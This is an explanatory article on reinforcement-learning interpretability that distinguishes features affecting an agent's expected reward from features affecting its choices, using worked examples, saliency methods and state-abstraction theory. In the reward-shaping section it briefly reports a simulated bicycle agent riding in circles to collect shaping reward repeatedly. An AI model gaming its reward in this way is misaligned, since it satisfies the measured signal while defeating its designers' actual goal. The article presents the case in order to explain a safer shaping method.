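# Value Dependence and Decision Dependence in Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

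## Values, choices and saliency maps

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. What it learns is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, which people can't simply read. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to work out why such an agent acted as it did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. Many of the explanations rank the agent's observations by how much they mattered. But an observation can affect the agent's estimate of how well it will do without affecting the action it takes, or the reverse.

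*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that decides each day how much to water a crop, with the goal of a large harvest. Pests reduce the harvest, so an agent that observes them should expect less reward. But changing the amount of water doesn't affect the pests, so the right amount of irrigation stays the same. An explanation based on expected reward would still list pests among the reasons for today's watering.

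The example is a caution about a measure of importance that Wang and colleagues propose. It is only an illustration, because their simulated farm has variables for rainfall, humidity, solar radiation and crop weight, but none for pests. It also assumes that pests do about the same damage to a watered crop as to a dry one, which might not be true in a real field.

### A farm with two actions

A toy version of the farm is enough to introduce the standard vocabulary. On the day before harvest, the agent has two actions, to water or to wait.

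The *state* is the situation the agent faces at that moment, and a *feature* is one component of what it observes. The two features here are whether the soil is dry and whether there are pests. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each step. Watering gives a reward of −2 today. If the soil is dry and there are no pests, tomorrow's harvest gives a reward of 20 with watering and 15 without. The *discount* is a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 20 tomorrow is worth 18 today.

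The *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Suppose that in this state the agent waters with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2. The *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(water) = −2 + 0.9 × 20 = 16

Q(wait) = 0 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.5

The *state value*, V(s), is what the agent can expect from the state under its policy, so it is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's probabilities: 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 13.5 = 15.5. The *advantage*, A(s,a), is Q(s,a) minus V(s), which is 0.5 for watering and −2 for waiting. Weighted by the same probabilities, advantages always average to zero (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), so they only rank the actions available in a state and don't show whether the state itself is good.

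The *action gap* is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the second best, which is 2.5 here. It matters because a trained agent has only estimates of the Q-values. If the network's estimate is 1.5 too low for watering and 1.5 too high for waiting, the agent waits and loses reward. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) found in experiments that the gap plays a central part in how well agents perform when they choose the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

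A state can have a high value without a wide gap between the values of its actions. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 for entering the goal at the bottom end. With a discount factor of 1, both moves from the middle cell are worth exactly 1, since the agent can eventually reach the goal after either move. The cell has the highest possible value, but the Q-values don't distinguish between the moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct move is worth 0.9 and the detour about 0.73, so the agent has a reason to go straight to the goal.

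Suppose the features of the farm change one at a time. Pests reduce the harvest by 5 whatever the agent does. When the soil is moist, watering has no effect, so the harvest is 20 either way.

| State | Q(water) | Q(wait) | Best action | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry soil, no pests | 16 | 13.5 | water | 2.5 |
| Dry soil, pests | 11.5 | 9 | water | 2.5 |
| Moist soil, no pests | 16 | 18 | wait | 2 |

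Pests lower both Q-values by 4.5, which is the lost reward of 5 discounted by one day. Under the 80-to-20 policy, the state value drops from 15.5 to 11, while the advantages remain 0.5 and −2. The pests therefore change the expected reward (value dependence) but not the choice (decision dependence).

Moist soil, by contrast, changes the best action but not the Q-value of watering, which is 16 in both dry and moist soil. Ranking features only by how much they change the Q-value of the action taken would therefore put pests first and give moisture no importance, even though moisture alone determines the decision.

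### How agents turn numbers into actions

What an explainer can measure depends on which numbers the agent computes, and there are three common arrangements.

The simplest method, used by the deep Q-network (DQN), is to compute a Q-value for every action and choose the action with the largest. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a DQN on seven Atari games. Its input is the last four frames of the screen, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Its output layer has one unit for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass yields all the Q-values for a state. Training moves the Q-value of the action taken towards the reward that followed plus the discounted highest Q-value in the next state. The agent also makes some random moves during training to keep exploring. Mnih and colleagues lowered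 the share of random moves from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and held it there.

A DQN has no policy network. Its one network outputs a value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest value. An explainer can compare these values to find the agent's choice and subtract them to find the action gap. The values are therefore enough to distinguish the role of pests from that of moisture, provided that the explainer looks at more than one of them.

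An agent can also treat the Q-values as weights in a lottery. The usual formula is the softmax, which gives action a the probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b and τ, the temperature, sets how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Murphy tabulates some cases with two actions and a temperature of 1. Estimated rewards of 4 and 6 give probabilities of 12% and 88%, and estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 give 45% and 55%. An agent that takes the best action apart from a 10% share of random moves would split 5% to 95% in both cases, because it registers which estimate is larger and ignores by how much.

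On the farm, a temperature of about 1.8 produces the 80-to-20 split used above. The split is the same with pests in the field, because it depends only on the difference between the two Q-values, which pests don't change. The explainer queries the same Q-network as before but can now convert its outputs into probabilities. This helps in practice because the probabilities shift slightly whenever the difference between Q-values does, whereas the largest-value rule gives the same answer until two actions tie and then flips.

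In the third arrangement, actor-critic, the agent learns its policy directly. One network (the actor) outputs the probabilities of the actions, and a second (the critic) estimates the value of the state. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, a well-known agent of this type. After a few steps of play, the algorithm estimates the advantage by adding the discounted rewards received to the critic's discounted estimate for the state where the agent ended up, then subtracting the critic's estimate for the state where it began. Training makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

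Suppose the agent on the farm waters dry soil and the critic is accurate. Without pests, the return is 16 and the critic's estimate is 15.5. With pests, they are 11.5 and 11. The actor's training signal is the difference, which is +0.5 in both cases. An accurate critic's estimate has to account for the pests, and subtracting it removes their effect from the actor's training signal.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) follows the same plan and is among the most widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced its distinctive feature, a clipped training objective. Once an update has moved an action's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, the objective offers no further gain for moving it in that direction.

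An explainer of an actor-critic agent can query the actor for action probabilities and the critic for the state value. A3C has no separate Q-values to query, although some related algorithms do learn them; Murphy lists soft actor-critic as learning both a policy and Q(s,a). After training, the critic takes no part in selecting actions, so an explanation computed from it explains a number that the agent did not use when it acted.

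However, the policy and value networks often share most of their layers. A3C typically has a softmax output for the policy and a linear output for the state value, with all other layers shared. For PPO, *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the two networks usually share parameters in practice, especially when the input is an image. Some implementations keep them separate. In *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the PPO actor and critic each have two hidden layers of 64 units but share no parameters. When layers are shared, the information the critic uses to detect pests passes through units that also feed the policy, so the argument about the training signal does not guarantee that the policy ignores that information.

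### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* assigns each input feature or pixel a score meant to show how much it mattered to an output of the network. For a video game, the map looks like a heat map laid over the screen. The idea came from image classifiers, where it is easy to choose which output to explain. If the network has labelled a picture "dog", the map is meant to show which pixels raised the score for "dog". A reinforcement-learning agent has several outputs to choose from, including the state value, the Q-value of the action taken and the probability of that action. Each of the three main ways of computing the scores can be applied to more than one of these outputs.

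*Gradient* methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. They take little compute, but they describe only the effects of very small changes. They also can't be applied directly to a DQN's choice of action, because a very small change to the input almost never changes which Q-value is largest, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. The explainer has to differentiate something smoother, and the Q-value or the state value is the obvious choice.

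The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes gradient maps that researchers drew for a dueling network in a driving game. A dueling network computes the state value and the advantages in separate streams. The map for the advantage stream highlighted nearby cars in critical situations. It highlighted nothing when the road was clear, as it should, because the choice of action hardly matters then.

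*Perturbation* methods change the input, for example by blurring a patch of the screen or removing a chess piece, then run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Because the change to the input can be large, it can push an agent over a decision boundary that a gradient would miss. It can also shift the values of all the actions together. In a chess position discussed in *Explain Your Move* (2019), removing the white queen changed the Q-values of all the moves by roughly the same amount. Pests have the same kind of effect in the farm example.

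*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. To explain an agent's output, the explainer treats the features as players. It reveals them one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages that change over all possible orders. In the farm example, suppose each feature is equally likely to take either of its values, independently of the other, and the explainer averages over any feature still hidden. With both features hidden, Q(water) averages 13.75. Revealing that there are no pests raises it by 2.25, whether this comes first or second, and revealing that the soil is dry doesn't change it, so the absence of pests has a Shapley value of 2.25 and the dry soil has a value of 0.

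We can apply the same procedure to the probability that the agent waters, assuming that it always takes the action with the higher Q-value. With both features hidden, the probability is 0.5. Revealing that the soil is dry raises it to 1, and revealing the pest feature never changes it. The soil now gets all the credit because we are explaining a different output, even though the agent, state and arithmetic are the same.

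*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) draws the distinction in general terms, stating that Shapley values explain predictions when applied to a value function and the agent's decisions when applied to a policy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) accordingly starts from the policy and analyses how features influence the probability of each action. A finished heat map does not show which of these outputs was used to produce it, so a reader who wants to know why the agent acted will naturally take any such map as the answer. The reader can then mistake a feature that changes how much reward the agent expects for one that changes what the agent does.

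## What it means for a value or a decision to depend on a feature

The farm example had only two features and two actions, so a small table was enough to separate the role of pests from that of soil moisture. Classifying the features of a larger agent requires definitions that apply to any feature in any state.

### Value dependence and decision dependence

Take an agent in state s. Change one feature to another value that it could have, leave every other feature as it is, and call the resulting state s′. The agent shows *value dependence* on the feature at s if at least one such change gives

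Q(s′,a) ≠ Q(s,a) for some action a, or V(s′) ≠ V(s).

It shows *decision dependence* on the feature at s if at least one such change gives

π(a|s′) ≠ π(a|s) for some action a.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value gives that action a probability of 1, so the second condition means that it takes a different action in s′.

Both definitions concern a single state. Across a whole task, the agent depends on a feature if the condition holds in at least one state, and is independent of it otherwise. A feature's role can change partway through a task. In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) used a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drives them to a destination. Until the taxi has picked up the passenger, the destination does not affect where it should drive. Jong and Stone found in their tests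 that once the passenger is aboard, the best move depends on the destination in all but four squares, where the layout makes north a best move whatever the destination. The taxi also loses 1 point with each step, so a distant destination should lower its expected reward even before the pick-up. The destination therefore affects only the value at first, and later affects the decision as well.

Value dependence covers both the Q-values and the state value because they can respond differently to a feature. If an agent chooses by comparing its Q-values, a feature can change the decision only by changing at least one Q-value, but the state value may stay the same.

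An actor-critic agent can choose actions more freely, because its policy is a separate output from its value estimates. In the middle cell of Murphy's corridor, without discounting, an actor could pick between the two equally good moves according to whether a randomly flickering lamp was on. It would still reach the goal eventually, so none of the true values would depend on the lamp, even though the decision would.

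The definitions also hold every other feature fixed, and this choice can change the result. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, a car has to cover a set distance as fast as possible and come to rest at the end. It observes both the distance it has covered and the distance that remains. It accelerates until the remaining distance reaches a critical value and then brakes, so changing only the distance covered never changes the action. But a car that had really covered more distance would have less left. When Wang and colleagues let the remaining distance adjust in this way, they found that the two distances were equally important, with their importance peaking around the time the car starts to brake.

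The definitions hold the other features fixed while one changes, so they show which inputs the agent's rule responds to. Letting the other features adjust would show how events in the world lead to an action. Holding them fixed sometimes produces states that could never occur, such as one in which the two parts of a road don't add up to its length.

### What a shared shift leaves unchanged

Pests had no effect on the decision because they lowered both Q-values by the same amount. To state this in general, write each Q-value as a sum of two parts:

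Q(s,a) = b(s) + c(s,a)

The first part, b(s), is the same for every action in the state, and the second, c(s,a), can differ between actions. Changing b(s) alters neither the highest-scoring action nor the softmax probabilities:

1. b(s) + c(s,a) ≥ b(s) + c(s,a′) exactly when c(s,a) ≥ c(s,a′), so b(s) has no effect on which action scores highest.
2. exp((b(s) + c(s,a))/τ) = exp(b(s)/τ) × exp(c(s,a)/τ), and the factor exp(b(s)/τ) appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels.

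The size of b(s) doesn't affect either line, so a feature that enters only b(s) could move every Q-value by a million without changing what the agent does. Ties don't change this as long as the agent breaks them consistently, as *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes when it defines the policy that takes the highest Q-value. A shared shift leaves the same actions tied for the highest Q-value, so a rule that depends only on which actions are tied will pick the same one.

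The split into b and c is not unique. We can add any number to b(s) and subtract it from every c(s,a) in the same state, and the Q-values stay the same. One familiar choice makes b the state value and c the advantage. Another uses the Q-value of some reference action as b. On the farm without pests, different choices give different accounts of what happens when the soil goes from dry to moist:

| What we use as b | b in dry soil | b in moist soil | Change in b |
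|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of watering | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Q-value of waiting | 13.5 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Highest Q-value | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Plain average of the two | 14.75 | 17 | 2.25 |

So there is no single answer to the question of how much of the soil's effect the two actions share. The *contrast*, meaning the difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state, doesn't have this problem. Since b(s) cancels in the subtraction,

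Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = c(s,a) − c(s,a′)

and the result is the same for every possible split. Watering minus waiting is 2.5 in dry soil and −2 in moist soil, whichever row of the table we prefer.

Contrasts therefore provide a test for a shared shift. Changing a feature moves all the Q-values in a state by the same amount if and only if it leaves every contrast in that state unchanged.

For a softmax agent with a fixed temperature, this is also an exact test for decision dependence. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals their contrast divided by τ, so the probabilities stay the same only if all the contrasts do. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value is less sensitive, because a contrast can grow or shrink without changing sign. Suppose both agents have the same Q-values, and a feature of the farm doubles the gap between watering and waiting from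 2.5 to 5. The feature would affect only the softmax agent's decision. With a temperature of 1.8, its probability of watering would rise from 80% to about 94%, while the other agent would water as before.

### An example with one large and one small term

Wang and colleagues give a one-step task that makes the gap between value and decision as wide as one likes. The agent observes two features, S1 and S2, and chooses an action a. All three can take any value from −1 to 1. The reward is

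100·S2 + a·S1

and because the task ends after one step, the Q-value is equal to the reward. The first term is the same for every action, so it can serve as b, and the second can serve as c. The best action is 1 when S1 is positive and −1 when S1 is negative, and S2 has no influence on it.

Suppose both features start at 0.5. Only the two extreme actions need checking, since the others always score somewhere between them.

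| State | Score of a = 1 | Score of a = −1 | Best action | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 = 0.5, S2 = 0.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 50.5 |
| S2 set to 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| S1 set to −0.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 | −1 | 50.5 |

Setting S2 to 0 lowers both scores by 50 but does not change the agent's choice. Setting S1 to −0.5 reverses the choice, but the new choice has the same expected return as the original, 50.5. A saliency score computed from the change in state value would therefore be 50 for S2 and 0 for S1.

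If we instead keep the action at 1 while changing S1, the action's Q-value falls from 50.5 to 49.5. S1 then gets a score of 1, still a fiftieth of the score for S2. Wang and colleagues' own value-based measure, which lets the agent choose again after the change, also ranks S2 first. The ranking comes from the coefficient of 100. Replacing it with 1,000 would make S2 look ten times as important without changing the agent's choice in any state.

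The result for S1 is exactly zero because the change reversed only its sign. The state value is 100·S2 + |S1|, where |S1| is the absolute value of S1. Moving S1 from 0.5 to either −0.8 or 0.8 raises the state value by 0.3, but only the move to −0.8 reverses the choice. The sign of S1 determines the decision but does not affect the state value.

### A feature that changes the decision and not the state value

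A different reward makes S1's kind of cancellation hold for every change. Let the Q-value be

Q = 100·s2 − (a − s1)²

where the features and the action again range from −1 to 1. We can think of s1 as the direction of a target and a as the direction in which the agent aims. The squared term is a penalty for missing. The agent does best by setting a equal to s1, which makes the penalty zero, so the state value is 100·s2. The position of the target alone fixes the action, and it never enters the state value.

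When both features are 0.5, the agent aims at 0.5 and its expected reward is 50. If the target moves to −0.5, the agent aims at −0.5, and its expected reward stays at 50 because it can hit a target anywhere in its range. However, the contrast between aiming at 0.5 and aiming at −0.5 changes from 1 to −1.

Gradient methods also fail to detect the target, s1. The derivative of the state value with respect to s1 is zero everywhere. Using the Q-value of the chosen action instead doesn't help, because its derivative with the action held fixed is 2(a − s1), which is also zero at the action the agent takes. A large enough change to s1 does have a visible effect if the action stays fixed. Moving the target to −0.5 while the agent keeps aiming at 0.5 lowers the Q-value by 1, though the same change to s2 lowers it by 100.

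Together, the examples fill all four combinations of the two kinds of dependence. The table assumes an agent that takes the highest-scoring action and measures value dependence by the state value:

| | Changes the decision | Doesn't change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the state value | Both: soil moisture on the farm, S1 in the task of Wang and colleagues | Value only: pests on the farm, S2 in the same task, s2 in the aiming task |
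| Doesn't change the state value | Decision only: s1, the direction of the target | Neither: the colour of the farm's gate |

If we used Q-values instead of the state value, the decision-only cell would be empty, because an agent that compares Q-values can't change its choice unless at least one of them changes. But explanations based only on the Q-value of the action taken can still miss a feature that affects the decision, as they did with soil moisture on the farm.

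An explanation of the aiming agent based on its state value would therefore include s2, which has no influence on the aim, and omit s1, which determines it. A reader who knew that such explanations include irrelevant features might remove s2, but couldn't recover s1 from the explanation.

### What the best policy can ignore

The same distinction arises in research on *state abstraction*, which aims to speed up learning by treating some states as if they were the same. The main question there is which differences between states an agent can safely ignore, rather than which ones its values or decisions depend on. Ignoring a feature is one kind of abstraction because it merges all the states that differ only in that feature.

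Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organised earlier proposals into a hierarchy. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical model of reinforcement-learning tasks.) The same researchers summarise it in a shorter paper, where Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list five types of abstraction according to what each preserves. Three of them bear directly on values and decisions. In their notation an asterisk stands for optimal behaviour, so Q*(s,a) is the Q-value of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards. Applied to a single feature, the conditions are:

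- *Q\*-irrelevance*: changing the feature leaves Q*(s,a) the same for every action.
- *a\*-irrelevance*: changing the feature leaves both the best action and its value the same.
- *π\*-irrelevance*: changing the feature leaves the best action the same, whatever happens to its value.

Q*-irrelevance implies a*-irrelevance, because if no Q-value changes, neither the highest value nor the action that achieves it can change. In turn, a*-irrelevance implies π*-irrelevance, which requires only that the best action stay the same.

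Neither implication holds in reverse. If a heatwave on the farm damaged only unwatered crops, it would lower Q(wait) in dry soil from 13.5 to 9, but watering would still be best and still be worth 16. The heatwave would therefore be a*-irrelevant in that soil but not Q*-irrelevant. Pests are a counterexample to the other converse, because watering stays best but its value falls from 16 to 11.5.

Walsh and colleagues found features of both kinds in one small grid world. Each state consists of the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action advances the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter, with a penalty that is always 1. Their algorithm kept the colour, Y and X when it had to preserve Q*, Y and X when it had to preserve the best action and its value, and X alone when it had to preserve only the best action. It dropped the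 counter in all three cases. The colour affects the penalty for an action but not the best action or its value. Y affects the best action's value but not which action is best, so it plays the same role as pests.

These conditions correspond closely to the table of four combinations. For optimal Q-values without ties, a value-only feature is one that is π*-irrelevant but not a*-irrelevant, and a feature that affects neither the state value nor the decision is a*-irrelevant. The hierarchy does not distinguish a decision-only feature, such as the direction of the target, from soil moisture. Both fail all three conditions, even though the direction of the target leaves the state value unchanged.

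Abstractions also differ in how much detail they discard. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adapting a definition from Li and colleagues, calls abstraction A *finer* than abstraction B if B merges every pair of states that A merges. The most compact abstraction that preserves Q* is therefore finer than the most compact one that preserves only the best action. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), the finest abstraction in the full hierarchy is bisimulation, which merges states only if they match in their rewards and in where each action leads, and the coarsest groups states by their optimal action.

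### From the best policy to a trained agent

The hierarchy describes the task, but an explanation has to describe an agent that may have learned the task imperfectly. Even an optimal agent's decisions can depend on a feature that is irrelevant to the task, because a state may have more than one best action. Jong and Stone allow for such ties in their definition of *policy irrelevance*, which counts a feature as irrelevant at a state if some single action is optimal for every value the feature could take, with the other features fixed. An agent that breaks ties differently for different values of the feature would still show decision dependence on it.

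They illustrate this with a task that has two binary features, X and Y, and two actions, here called A and B. When X is 0, A earns nothing and leads to a state where either action earns 3. B earns 1 and leads to a state where A earns nothing and B earns 1. Both later states have X equal to 1 and differ only in Y. The agent can collect 3 in total by starting with A, but at most 2 by starting with B. It is therefore optimal to take A when X is 0 and B when X is 1, and following this rule doesn't require knowing Y.

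Jong and Stone then trained an agent on the task for 50 episodes. In the state where both actions earn 3, it had learned values of 3.00 for A and 2.60 for B. An agent that chooses the action with the higher learned value takes A in that state and B in the other state with X equal to 1. Its decision depends on Y, although an optimal policy can ignore Y. So to classify a trained agent's features, we have to apply the definitions to its own policy and Q-values rather than to those of an optimal agent.

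The same task shows why an agent may need a feature for learning that it doesn't need for acting. If we hide Y, the two later states look identical, so A and B appear to lead to the same place, and B earns 1 more on the way. The agent learns to start with B and collects 2 instead of 3. Once X is 1, Y doesn't affect what the agent needs to do, but it does affect the value of the state. Without that difference in value, the agent can't learn that A was the better first move.

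This problem is general. Walsh and colleagues report that planning with an abstraction produces an optimal policy for the original task if the abstraction preserves either Q* or the best action and its value, but can produce a suboptimal policy if it preserves only the best action. The results are similar for Q-learning, the update rule that the DQN uses. Q-learning converges to optimal behaviour if the abstraction preserves Q*. If the abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle unless the agent explores in a fixed way, but the highest-valued actions are still optimal. If it preserves only the best action, Q-learning can settle on the wrong actions. In the grid world, X alone is enough to write down the best policy, but standard planning methods that use only X get the policy wrong.

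Training an agent to predict values therefore encourages it to track features that never affect its choices. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) notes that a representation satisfying Q*-irrelevance can arise as a by-product of training a network end to end through its value function. Such a representation can't merge two states with different Q-values, so on the farm it would have to distinguish fields with pests from fields without them. Finding information about pests inside the network would then be evidence that the agent uses that information to estimate its reward, but it wouldn't show that pests affect how much the agent waters.

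## Why many features change the value of every action alike

Many tasks have features that, like the pests on the farm, change the expected reward but not the best action. These features would remain even if better training gave the agent the exact Q-values, because they result from how the task assigns rewards and how little a single action can achieve.

### Facts that no action can change

An agent's future reward depends partly on things it can't influence. Suppose it has earned a bonus that it will receive at a fixed time, whatever it does until then. The bonus raises the Q-value of every action by the same amount. Points already received don't raise Q-values, because Q-values include only future reward. A score counter like the one in Pac-Man therefore affects the exact Q-values only if it helps to predict later points.

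We can state a condition under which a feature has exactly this effect. Let x be a part of the state that changes by itself, such as the weather, and let y be everything else. Suppose that the reward at each step is r₁(x) + r₂(y,a), and that x and y have no influence on each other. The optimal Q-values then split into two terms:

Q*(s,a) = B(x) + Q₂*(y,a)

B(x) is the expected discounted sum of the r₁ rewards, and Q₂* is the optimal Q-value in a version of the task whose only reward is r₂. Since x appears only in B(x), which is the same for every action, it can't change which action is best.

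Pests that always destroy 5 units of harvest meet this condition. Pests that eat a fixed share of the crop don't, because they destroy more of a large harvest than of a small one. In dry soil, the Q-values would be:

| Share of the harvest eaten | Q(water) | Q(wait) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13.5 | water |
| One third | 10 | 9 | water |
| Two thirds | 4 | 4.5 | wait |

If pests eat two thirds of the crop, the extra harvest from watering is worth only 1.5 after discounting, less than the cost of 2. The agent still can't control the pests, but they now affect what its actions are worth.

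*Increasing the Action Gap* describes an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Eating it earns a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of sending the agent to a bad state. The agent cannot change the value of the bad state, which is −2(1 + ε)/γ under every policy, where γ is the discount and ε is a small positive number. In the good state, abstaining is better than eating by ε. With ε = 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the good state is worth 0 and the bad state about −2.04. The difference in value between the two states is therefore about 200 times the difference between the two actions in the good state.

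### One action rarely matters much

Q-values in the same state also tend to be close together because an agent can often recover from one poor action. In a longer version of Murphy's corridor, with a reward of 1 for entering the goal and a discount of 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal from d steps away has a state value of 0.99^(d−1).

When the agent is 10 steps from the goal, a step towards it has a value of 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. A step the wrong way uses one step and leaves the agent 11 steps away, so its value is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895. The two actions differ in value by about 0.018. The state value varies much more with distance, falling from 1 at one step away to about 0.61 at 50 steps away, a difference of about 0.39.

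Suppose an explainer changes the distance to the goal from 10 steps to 50 and keeps the direction the same. The Q-value of the correct step falls by 0.302 and that of the wrong step by 0.296, so nearly all of the change is shared, and the best action stays the same. If the explainer instead moves the goal to the other side of the agent, still 10 steps away, the best action reverses. But the state value doesn't change, and the Q-value of the originally correct step falls by only 0.018. A saliency score based on that Q-value would make distance look about 17 times as important as direction.

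Increasing the distance from 10 to 50 steps shrinks the action gap from 0.018 to 0.012, so the action values don't all change by exactly the same amount. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value would act the same at both distances. A softmax agent with a temperature of 0.01 would step the right way 86% of the time at 10 steps and 77% at 50, so its decision would depend somewhat on distance.

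All this depends on the agent being able to walk back. If the cell behind it were a pit that ended the episode with no reward, the agent would lose the full 0.914 by taking the wrong step.

### Shorter steps, smaller gaps

Many agents act several times a second, which makes each action matter even less. Suppose the agent in the corridor moves at the same speed but in smaller steps, and we adjust the discount so that a reward loses value at the same rate over time. The distances below are still in the original units.

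| Small steps per original step | Cost of one wrong step at distance 10 | Difference in value between distances 1 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.00018 | 0.39 |

As steps get shorter, the value lost by one wrong action shrinks in proportion, while the difference in value between states hardly changes. With 100 small steps per original step, the difference between states is about 2,100 times the loss from a wrong action.

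Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, made this argument for control problems in general and illustrated it with a simple one. The agent controls the velocity u of a point at position x, and pays a cost at the rate x² + u². If each action lasts for a time Δt, we can rearrange Baird's formula for the optimal Q-value as

Q*(x,u) = −k₂x² − Δt·k₃(k₁x + u)²

where the three constants are close to 1 for short steps without discounting. The first term is the state value, and the action appears only in the second, which shrinks with Δt. With Δt = 0.0001, an agent at x = 1 that stays still for one step loses only about 0.0001 compared with the best action. Yet being at x = 1 instead of x = 0 costs it about 1. The position also determines the best action, −k₁x, so it affects both the value and the decision. But almost all of its effect on the Q-values comes from the state value.

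Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved a general version. An action that lasts for a short time δt earns a reward proportional to δt and moves the state by a distance proportional to δt. If the state value changes smoothly from one state to the next, it too can change only by an amount of that order. Therefore

Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(δt)

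where O(δt) stands for a remainder that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. Tallec and colleagues also show that the state values themselves settle on a limit as δt shrinks, so the differences between states generally don't vanish.

The theorem has a direct consequence for saliency. If changing a feature turns state s into s′, then for every action

Q(s′,a) − Q(s,a) = V(s′) − V(s) + O(δt)

When steps are short, a map of changes in any action's Q-value therefore looks almost the same as a map of changes in the state value. Any information the Q-values contain about which action to choose is in their small differences from the state value.

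Common test tasks fall in this range. In the simulated bicycle task in *Increasing the Action Gap*, the agent acts every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride to a goal one kilometre away typically takes at least 50,000 steps. In the paper's Atari games, the agent typically picks a new action every four frames, or 15 times a second.

Small gaps also make learning harder, because estimation errors can hide them. In Baird's simulations with noise or short steps, Q-learning took more than 100,000 times as long as an algorithm that learns advantages divided by the length of the step. This division keeps the differences between actions from vanishing. Some learning rules widen the gaps. *Increasing the Action Gap* describes one that lowers the Q-values of actions that currently look inferior. With this rule, a DQN scored significantly better on 37 of 60 Atari games and worse on one. A trained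 agent's gaps can therefore be larger than those between the task's exact Q-values.

The smoothness assumption can also fail. Tallec and colleagues give the example of swinging a pendulum upright. From some starting positions and speeds it can go straight up, while from others it first has to swing back and forth. The optimal value jumps at the boundary between these two groups, where a single brief action can matter a great deal.

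### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can also add a shared shift to an agent's values on purpose. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. This can go wrong, as Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on each lap.

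Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. To see why this is safe, follow an agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

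The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the discount is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes, even if it rides in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive extra rewards, but the discounted total is the same for every policy.

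The sum doesn't depend on the first action or on anything that follows, so for any policy the new Q-value is

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Q* becomes Q* − Φ(s). This shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action, the advantages and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward for transitions that preserves the optimal policies in every task must take this form, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant.

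*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, for tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the last term remains and changes the agent's return by an amount that depends on where and when the agent finishes. The potential must also not depend on the action. If it did, the same cancellation would leave −Φ(s₀,a₀), which can differ between actions and so change which one is best.

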